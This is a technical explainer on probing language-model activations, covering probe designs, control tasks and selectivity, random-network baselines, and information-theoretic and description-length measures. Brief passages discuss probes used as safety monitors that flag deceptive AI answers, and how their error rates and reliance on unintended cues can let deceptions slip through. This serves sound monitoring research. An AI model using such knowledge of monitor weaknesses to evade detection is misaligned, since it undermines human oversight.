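# From What Representations Encode to What Probes Can Detect: The Change of Goal in Probing Language Models

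## What a probe is and the two claims it can support

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity without changing the network. It uses the numbers the network computes at an intermediate step to predict a property, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a statement is false. Researchers in language processing first used probes to find out what information those numbers contain. AI-safety researchers later used them to flag deception, misuse or other unwanted behaviour while a model runs. The two kinds of experiment are similar and often produce the same kind of score, but the score has to support a different conclusion in each.

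### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, usually mixing in information from other tokens. An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) uses $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. Layer 0 refers to the looked-up vectors, which don't depend on context. The paper studies BERT, a Google model trained largely to fill in masked words. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token at each layer.

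In one example, a sentence says that a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". Classifiers reading the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. At higher layers, after the classifiers had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, meaning the team. The activation for the same word changes from layer to layer as the model uses more of the context.

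### Three ways to build a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, saves the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier that maps each activation to its label. The model's own weights stay fixed because otherwise, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out, the network could rearrange its representations to suit the probing task. The researcher fits the probe on one set of examples, the training data, and scores it on another, the held-out data, because a classifier with enough weights can do well on the training data by memorising it.

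The simplest common design is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define it as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ holds one row of weights per label, $b$ holds one offset per label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to put as much probability as possible on the correct labels. With two labels, the probe needs only one weight vector $w$ and one offset $b$, and it answers "yes" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$.

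A probe with one hidden layer adds a step in between:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

A multilayer perceptron probe computes several weighted sums of the activation, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the results. This lets it draw a bent boundary between labels instead of the flat one a linear probe is limited to. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tried a version with 1,024 such sums in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*.

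The difference-of-means method needs hardly any fitting. Average the activations of the "yes" examples to get $\mu_+$, average those of the "no" examples to get $\mu_-$, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The score of a new activation is $d \cdot h$, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of a thousand. Two verbs sit at (3, 0) and (5, 2), and two nouns at (0, 0) and (2, 2). The verbs average (4, 1) and the nouns average (1, 1), so $d$ = (3, 0), and the halfway point has a first coordinate of 2.5. The probe labels a word a verb if its first coordinate is greater than 2.5, which classifies all four words correctly.

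If the verbs are instead at (1, 0) and (7, 6), and the nouns at (0, 1) and (4, 5), the difference of means is (2, 0). The boundary is then where the first number equals 3, which misclassifies one verb and one noun. A linear probe with $w$ = (1, −1) and $b$ = 0 classifies all four correctly, because the first number is larger than the second for both verbs and smaller for both nouns.

In a third arrangement, with verbs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and nouns at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them. A probe with two hidden units can separate them, because $\max(0, x+y) + \max(0, -x-y)$ equals 2 for the verbs and 0 for the nouns. So whether a probe finds the verbs depends partly on the probe, even when the activations are the same.

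### What the early studies asked

In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors. The researchers did this because a neural network, such as a translation system or a language model, might work very well while nobody could say what its vectors represented.

Alain and Bengio, who worked with images, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They asked whether a given place in the model contains any information about some factor. In a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. No layer can add information about the photograph that the input lacked, so the layers had made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. A claim that a model encodes something is usually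 as much about this ease of use as about whether the information is present. They also found that the random layers of a network for recognising handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training, an early sign that a good score is not necessarily evidence of learning.

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) studies how a small network solves nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading from left to right. Just after the 3, a network that works out each bracket separately should hold −1, the value of the inner bracket, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The researchers trained probes, which they called "diagnostic classifiers", to predict each of these sequences of intermediate values from the network's activations. They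 used linear probes so that the probe would read out a value rather than compute it. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at 0.52 with the bracket values. They concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy, which is a claim about how the network works and not only about what its activations contain.

In work on natural language, probes began to target grammatical properties. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested vectors that summarise a whole sentence. Their ten tasks included predicting the sentence's length, the tense of its main verb, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They reasoned that if a classifier could predict the tense from the vector, the network was storing tense in readable form.

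Other studies probed vectors for single words in context. Liu and colleagues ran linear probes on BERT and on ELMo, a slightly older language model that processes text in both directions. Probes on the best ELMo layer identified parts of speech with 97.26% accuracy, compared with 90.49% for GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, extended the comparison to relations between words and phrases and found that context helped more with syntax than with meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed BERT layer by layer and found that parts of speech appeared first, followed by phrase structure, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

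### What 97% does and does not establish

All of this work aims to show that a representation contains information about a property, or makes it easily available. This is an encoding claim. A detection claim is that a probe flags a behaviour reliably enough for a stated use. A score of 97% on held-out data is not enough to establish either claim, and each needs different additional evidence.

The worry with the encoding claim is that the probe may have learned the property itself rather than found it in the representation. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* breaks the claim into testable conditions. The representation must have features that a particular family of classifiers, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can use to predict the property on held-out examples, and these features must predict it better than a baseline representation does. The 97% result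 is evidence for every condition except the comparison with a baseline, which is where problems tend to arise. A flexible enough probe can recover from a representation anything it could have recovered from the sentence, provided that the representation preserves the sentence. The probe's success therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned the property, just as training a network to find dogs in photographs doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise dogs.

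Stanford NLP describes experiments in which a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.0% accuracy on part of speech from ELMo's second layer. The same kind of probe reached 97.1% on a random baseline, in which the part of the network that mixes in context was untrained. A probe can get such a score by memorizing a part of speech for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it receives the vector for "walk", regardless of the word's role in the sentence.

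The tie does not prove that ELMo's second layer lacks grammatical information, since two probes can reach the same score in different ways. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to help distinguish them. The labels in these tasks are random, so a probe can solve them only by memorising. Even strong evidence that a representation encodes information does not show that the model uses it, which Belinkov counts among the main limitations of probing.

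The problem for the detection claim is that accuracy doesn't distinguish missed deceptions from false alarms. With 1,000 deceptive answers and 1,000 honest ones in the held-out data, 97% accuracy means 60 mistakes. If all 60 are missed deceptions, the probe catches 94% of the deceptive answers and raises no false alarms. If all 60 are false alarms, it catches every deceptive answer but wrongly flags 6% of the honest ones.

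If both probes ran on 100,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, with the same error rates, the second would catch all 100 but also raise 5,994 false alarms. The first would catch about 94, but its number of false alarms is uncertain, because zero in a sample of 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or about 300 false alarms here. Accuracy does not show this difference, since it is the same for both probes. If only 3% of the held-out answers were deceptive, even a probe that never flagged anything would have 97% accuracy. Other scores, such as AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, are not sufficient by themselves either, because someone still has to choose a threshold.

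All of these figures also hold only if the answers the probe sees in use resemble the held-out ones. Held-out data usually come from the same collection as the training data, with the same topics and prompts and often the same model. A detection claim therefore needs error rates measured in the setting where the probe will run, or a similar one.

To claim that a probe can detect a property, we don't need to know how much of its accuracy comes from the probe and how much from the representation. The tagger built on random layers, with 97.1% accuracy, is a problem for anyone arguing that training put grammar into the network, but it works fine for tagging similar text.

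### Why neither claim implies the other

A probe can reveal real structure in a model's activations even if it is a poor detector. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the words that needed correcting in ungrammatical sentences. The probe on the larger BERT model scored 46.46 out of 100, and the one on GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, scored 14.94. Even the higher score is too low for marking essays. But because both probes were linear, the gap between them is decent evidence that BERT's activations make information about grammatical errors available that fixed word vectors do not.

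A low score does not show that the information is missing, either. On the same task, ELMo scored 29.37 with a linear probe and 47.45 with a probe that had a hidden layer. Part of that rise may come from what the larger probe itself learned, but the linear score alone would not have justified concluding that the information was absent.

Conversely, a probe can detect a property well by relying on an unintended cue. Conneau and colleagues ensured that no main verb in the training sentences was also a main verb in the test sentences, so that a probe for tense could not simply memorise verbs. But a probe could still use the majority tense of the whole sentence, which matched the tense of the main verb in 95.2% of the test sentences. A probe on the average of the word vectors, which discards word order, reached 89.1% accuracy. A probe on one of their encoders reached 89.5% when the encoder had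 been trained on English–French translation, and 89.2% when it had not been trained.

Any of the three would sort sentences from novels into past and present about equally well. None of these scores shows that the vector singles out the main verb. A sentence like "He says they lied, cheated and ran" would distinguish the two abilities, because its main verb is in the present and most of its verbs are in the past.

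Tenney, Xia and colleagues found something similar in a task that required identifying the relation between two things named in a sentence. Probes on fixed word vectors did badly, and probes on ELMo did much better. But giving the weaker probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence closed more than 70% of the gap, so much of ELMo's advantage may not reflect better understanding. The word "caused", for example, identifies many cause-and-effect sentences. A detector built on that word would keep working as long as people who write about causes keep using it.

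## Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible enough probe can learn a task from any representation that preserves the sentence, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can memorise.

Stanford NLP illustrates the problem with a made-up language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network marks each word with one of two symbols, which do not distinguish R from S. If the probe sees only the symbols, its errors will show that this distinction is missing. But real activations also contain some information about each word's identity. A probe that can use this information can memorise which words are R and which are S, and so score well on a distinction that the network never made.

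### Untrained networks as a baseline

Before control tasks, the usual check was to run the same probe on an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with LSTMs, which are networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They trained some to predict the next word and others on tasks such as translating English into German, and they left one type with its random starting weights. Then they trained probes with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech from each network's activations.

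With all the labelled sentences, the probe reached 97.0% on the best language model and 93.8% on the untrained network, a gap of about three points. Giving each word its most frequent tag, without a network, scored 89.9%. When Zhang and Bowman kept only 1% of the labelled sentences, the probe still reached 94.8% on the trained network but fell to 74.5% on the untrained one, well below the 81.8% from the most-frequent-tag rule. On a harder task, with 1,327 labels describing how each word combines with its neighbours, the gap between the trained and untrained networks was 7.7 points with all the labelled sentences and about 22 with 1% of them.

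Their explanation was that an untrained network still passes along the identity of nearby words, and that a probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags, but only if it has enough examples. To check this, they trained probes to name a word a few positions away. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. This makes the three-point gap more impressive than it looks, because the trained networks supported better tagging while preserving less of the information about nearby words that a probe could use to memorise tags.

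*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the same comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent responses to emotion out of a standard analysis.) The test compares a trained network with $B$ copies that have fresh random weights. If $k$ of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

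$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. Linear probes on BERT for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies.

That result doesn't mean the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of it is available from the identity of the word, even after random layers. The test measures how much the trained network adds, and the answer depends on which parts the researcher randomises. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$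 of about 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. After the random layers it was still about 0.38. The final trained layers did better than that, which is some evidence that the network builds up spatial information, but much of it was already in the word vectors.

A random baseline compares two representations using the same probe. It doesn't directly measure what the probe can memorise, so it can't settle a tie like the one between ELMo's second layer and its untrained counterpart.

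### Giving every word a random label

A control task keeps the sentences, activations and set of possible labels, but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one label to each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and used it every time that word occurred.

A small control task can be built from two training sentences, "They walk the dog" and "The dog wants a walk", and four possible labels: noun, verb, pronoun and determiner. Each of the six word types gets a label at random. For example, "they" might get noun, "walk" determiner, "the" verb, "dog" verb, "wants" pronoun and "a" noun. The control labels for "They walk the dog" are then noun, determiner, verb, verb. In the real task, "walk" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, so a probe has to use the context to get both right. Context doesn't help in the control task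 because "walk" is a determiner both times.

The label "determiner" was assigned to "walk" at random after training, so no network could have learned it from ordinary text. A probe can learn such labels, but only by recognising each word and memorising its label separately.

Suppose the test sentence is "The walk tired the cat". The probe has seen "the" and "walk", so it can label three of the five words correctly. It has no way of knowing the random labels for "tired" and "cat", and will guess each correctly a quarter of the time. The best score it can expect is therefore 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. In general, if a share $s$ of the words in the test text also occurred in training, and guessing succeeds with probability $c$, then

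$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1 - s)\,c$$

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The researcher trains two probes of the same design on the same activations, one with the real labels and one with the control labels. If both score highly, the design can memorise a lot, so the first probe's score is weak evidence about the representation. If only the first probe scores highly, memorising words is a less likely explanation for its score.

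The rule that a word keeps its label is easy to leave out when describing control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without mentioning word types. If someone followed this literally and drew a new label for every occurrence of a word, a probe could learn nothing in training that would help it on the test set. Every probe would score at chance on held-out data, however well it memorised, and selectivity would be the ordinary accuracy minus a constant.

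The same thing happens if the training and test data share no words, since $s$ is then zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues on these grounds that control tasks don't apply to its probes. That seems right about memorisation, since a probe can't have memorised a held-out word. But the probe might still compute the count itself if the letters were easy to read from the activations, and keeping the words separate wouldn't prevent this.

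Using selectivity anyway can produce strange values. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used it to track 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models, open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Five of the properties were statistics about how often tokens and short sequences of tokens occur, and for these the test set shared no items with the training set. The control probes had a negative $R^2$, which means they did worse than always predicting the average, so subtracting their scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

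Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. Unlike words, most sentences occur only once, so a random label assigned to a sentence usually can't be tested on a second occurrence. The same problem arises when researchers randomise the labels of safety probes, which often classify whole prompts or answers.

### How much the probes could memorise

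Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on the first layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that linguists have annotated with 45 parts of speech. They drew the control labels in proportion to how often each part of speech occurs, so that both tasks had a similar balance of labels. Their default probes had hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on 39,832 sentences. The results for parts of speech, in percent, were:

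| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, narrowed | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, narrowed | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the score on the real task by 0.1 points and the score on the control task by 21.6. The larger probe is so much better at memorising that crediting ELMo with the extra 0.1 points would be rash. Even the linear probe got 71.2% on meaningless labels, probably because a few very common words make up much of any text and a probe can score well by learning those.

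A control score of 92.8% shows that the larger probe could have memorised most words, but not that it solved the real task that way. Hewitt and Liang looked for evidence in the probes' errors. The larger probe, which has a hidden layer, often mislabelled singular names ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. They suspected that it was picking up signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, and combining them into a distinction of its own. The linear probe made this mistake less often, but was considerably worse at the subtle distinction between adjectives and nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

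Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes, but it slightly reduced the selectivity of the probe with a hidden layer. This is because dropout discourages a classifier from learning quirks of individual training examples that don't hold elsewhere. The random label for "walk" holds in every held-out sentence containing "walk", so a probe that learns it isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

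Narrowing the probe, so that it has to reduce each activation to a few numbers before choosing a label, worked much better. (The caption to the results gives ten numbers for all the narrowed probes, but one passage in the text gives 45 for those with hidden layers.) Narrowing lowered the score by a tenth of a point on the real task and by 12 points on the control task, so predicting parts of speech didn't require the probe's 1,000 hidden units. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, as one would expect from Zhang and Bowman's result, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate labels.

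Selectivity was harder to achieve for grammatical links between words. In this task, the probe is given a word and has to pick the word it depends on. For a subject, that is the verb. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, so that the correct answer was always the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using a single matrix of weights, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's running text gives 16.7, which is the figure with dropout.) The probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7.

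Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the hidden-layer probe's control score to 84.3% and its real score to 90.5%, which raised its selectivity to 6.2. Training on fewer sentences worked less well because it substantially reduced accuracy on the real links. Even after tuning for selectivity, the most accurate probes for this task had hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure isn't available to a bilinear probe, so always choosing the most selective design would miss it.

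A model can encode a property even when the selectivity for it is negative. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every stage of training for how far a word is from the word it depends on and how deep it sits in the grammatical tree. Both properties depend heavily on context, while a control label depends only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations, so the control task was easier. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training. For many of the other properties they tested, the control score barely changed, so the selectivity curve was nearly the raw accuracy curve shifted downwards, and subtracting the control score made little difference to when a property seemed to appear.

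### Which layer of ELMo knows parts of speech?

Several earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes did better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang got the same result with their linear probe, which was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But the probe's selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first.

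Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. All of the second layer's advantage in selectivity therefore comes from a lower control score. The first layer is closer to the word vectors that ELMo starts from, and Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes do better there because words are easier to identify, not because the layer represents parts of speech better. Stanford NLP says that the result doesn't confirm this explanation and only reopens the question. The caution is deserved, because a layer could gain selectivity by making words harder to identify without representing grammar any better.

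Selectivity is more helpful with the tie between ELMo's second layer and the untrained network. With a hidden-layer probe, the control scores were 88.2% on the second layer and 95.5% on the untrained network. The probe on the second layer had less access to word identity but did just as well on the real task, so it was probably using something the network had learned in training. Zhang and Bowman made much the same argument about neighbouring words. The argument would be stronger if the second layer's control score were lower, since a probe that scores 88.2% can still recognise most of the words it sees.

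For grammatical links, the difference in selectivity between the first and second layers is less clear than Hewitt and Liang suggest. They describe the second layer as more selective across all probes and both tasks, but they report a selectivity of 6.7 for the bilinear probe on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

### Does the control score measure the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This seems to imply that the representation contributes nothing to the control score, so replacing it with a random one should leave the score about the same. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*.

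They used the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers, and a copy with all its weights reset at random. They compared a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer, and a method of their own that does without a separate classifier. This third method puts a string of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text, trains only those tokens, and reads the label off the model's prediction of what comes next. The accuracies in percent, for parts of speech and for a control task with a random part of speech per word, were:

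| Method | Trained GPT-2, real | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, real | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Every control score fell when the network was random, by 13 points for the linear probe and by 67 for prompting. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so Li and colleagues are right that nobody should read it as a measure of the probe alone.

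This result was partly predictable. To give "walk" its random label, a probe has to recognise "walk" from its activation, and some activations make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang note this when they describe the task, and their comparison of ELMo's layers depends on it. Their untrained baseline had a higher control score than the trained layers, the reverse of the result for the random GPT-2. One likely reason is that they kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the part that mixes in context, whereas Li and colleagues randomised the whole model.

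The objection doesn't apply to comparing two probes on the same activations, because the representation is the same for both. On the trained GPT-2, the linear probe had a selectivity of 40.81 and the hidden-layer probe 24.43, the same ordering as on ELMo. The ELMo evidence is cleaner, though, because in the GPT-2 experiment the hidden layer wasn't the only difference between the probes. The linear probe used only the last layer of GPT-2, while the other used a learned mixture of all 12.

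Prompting is a harder case because it ranks best of the three methods on one check and worst on the other. Li and colleagues considered it the best at extracting information without learning the task itself, since on the random network it barely beat always answering with the most common part of speech, which scores 12.58%. But it has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80. They took this as a contradiction and blamed the control task, but the two checks measure different abilities. A prompt works by steering the network, and a random network gives it very little to steer. On the trained network, prompting learned arbitrary labels well enough to score 74.48%, so memorisation of words is still a concern with this method.

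The objection is most serious for comparisons between representations. Selectivity can rise because the real score went up or because word identity became harder to read from the representation. Selectivity alone doesn't show which happened, so a researcher has to report both the real and control scores. Belinkov reviews later proposals that take other approaches. Control functions alter the representation instead of the labels, and description length accounts for a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

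## Mutual information, description length and probe complexity

A representation that encodes a property contains information about it, and information theory measures information in bits. In 2020 several research groups restated probing in these terms, but they gave conflicting advice about how powerful a probe should be.

### Measuring labels in bits

Entropy is the uncertainty about a label before anyone has seen the input. If the label $T$ takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy is

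$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A label that is equally likely to be "noun" or "verb" has an entropy of one bit, while one that is always "noun" has an entropy of zero.

Suppose a tiny language has three words. "Dog" is always a noun, "eat" is always a verb, and "walk" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. "Walk" makes up half of all text, and the other two words a quarter each. Nouns and verbs are then equally common, so $H(T)$ is 1 bit. Knowing the word $W$ removes all the uncertainty for "dog" and "eat" but none of it for "walk", which leaves half a bit on average. This remainder is the conditional entropy, $H(T \mid W)$. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty removed:

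$$I(T;W) = H(T) - H(T \mid W) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

If the rest of the sentence always shows which kind of "walk" it is, the whole sentence $S$ leaves no uncertainty about $T$, so $I(T;S)$ is 1 bit.

With real activations, nobody knows the true probability of each label, so researchers use the probabilities $q$ that a probe gives. The probe's cross-entropy, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct labels. Apart from luck on a finite sample, it can't be lower than the true conditional entropy. The probe therefore provides a lower bound on the mutual information between the labels and the activations $R$:

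$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

In the tiny language, a probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits, so the activations contain at least 0.85 bits about the label. If a larger probe raises that probability to 0.99 using the same activations, the bound tightens to about 0.99 bits.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues rejected this distinction because a probe can only learn the task from information that the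 representation contains.

They also objected to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language involves memorising many words. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, which speakers have to do. They answered the example of the hidden-layer probe that mislabelled names such as "Systems" by saying that more accurate probes misread a representation less often overall. This defence is weak here, because the larger probe's advantage on parts of speech was only 0.1 points.

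The trouble with measuring mutual information comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. It states that no computation on an input can increase the information it contains about something else. Pimentel and colleagues combined it with one mild assumption, that BERT never produces the same activation for two different words in context. The original sentence can then, in principle, be recovered from its activations by some inverse function, which gives

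$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last quantities are equal, so the middle one must equal them too. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

The proof does not depend on training, so it also holds for an untrained network that gives each sentence a distinct representation. If "encodes" means "has mutual information with", then BERT encodes every property that anyone could work out from the text, and no experiment is needed to show it. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence and called the search for syntax in such representations "nonsensical" under their own definition.

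### Control functions

A comparison can still be informative. Where a control task replaces the labels, a control function $\mathbf{c}$ replaces the representation with one that deliberately leaves something out. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

Pimentel and colleagues used control functions that replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. In the tiny language, the gain from an activation that preserves the sentence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. This half bit comes from the ambiguity of "walk" and would be the same for any network that preserved the sentence. As the researchers themselves pointed out, with perfect probes the gain measures how much context matters in a language, rather than a property of the representation.

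Experiments show that real probes are imperfect. Pimentel and colleagues ran multilingual BERT on eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the probe on fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, left 0.39, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits and the probe on fastText left 0.23, so the gain was −0.13 bits.

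The measured gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, although the data-processing inequality rules out a negative true gain. The researchers attributed this to limited training data, which left the probe on BERT further short of its ideal than the probe on fastText. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in every language but at most about 12%. These numbers depend on how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector, a factor that mutual information is meant to exclude.

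Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting the probe's loss into parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. One probe could have a lower loss than another because its representation contains more information or because the probe fits the true probabilities more closely. This seems right, and it accounts for fastText's better result in Turkish.

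Zhu and Rudzicz's second claim, that control tasks and control functions are equivalent up to irrelevant terms, is harder to accept. They derive it by treating the control labels as independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which is why a probe could predict more than 90% of them from ELMo's activations. Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by both criteria and reported that the rankings "highly agree", but the rank correlations in the three languages were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They considered these correlations strong because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave similarly low ones. It seems more natural to conclude that none of these rankings agree much. Belinkov nevertheless repeats in his review that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

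### Information that is hard to get at

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied directly to Pimentel and colleagues. They argued that if the data-processing inequality makes it pointless to measure mutual information, then measuring it was never the goal of probing. They gave the example of an encrypted letter, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the original because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but which is useless to a reader without the key or that power. Similarly, numbering every possible sentence would preserve all the information that BERT preserves, but nobody would want to predict parts of speech from the numbers. BERT makes the information in a sentence easier to use, much as decryption does for the letter.

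Pimentel and colleagues had largely conceded this. They wrote that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they left a proper definition of "ease of extraction" to future research. They noted that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough. Two proposals for measuring ease had appeared in the previous two months, one based on the length of a message and the other on limiting the computing power available to extract the information.

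### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a dataset. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both use the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so she also needs bits to get it to him. The description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe.

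Alice can pay for the probe in two ways. With a variational code, she sends the weights, spending few bits on any weight whose exact value doesn't matter. With an online code, she never sends them. She and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression, and both train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and $m$ blocks, the total is

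$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{b=2}^{m} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here the $x$ are activations, the $y$ are labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$.

Suppose there are 100 labels, each "noun" or "verb", and Alice sends them in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. Representation A separates nouns from verbs by a simple rule, and representation B only lets the probe recognise words one at a time. To keep the arithmetic short, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

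| Block | Labels already sent | A: probability of correct label | A: bits | B: probability of correct label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels | 0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 30 labels | 10 | 0.8 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| 60 labels | 40 | 0.95 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 30.9 |
| Total | | | 24.1 | | 70.9 |

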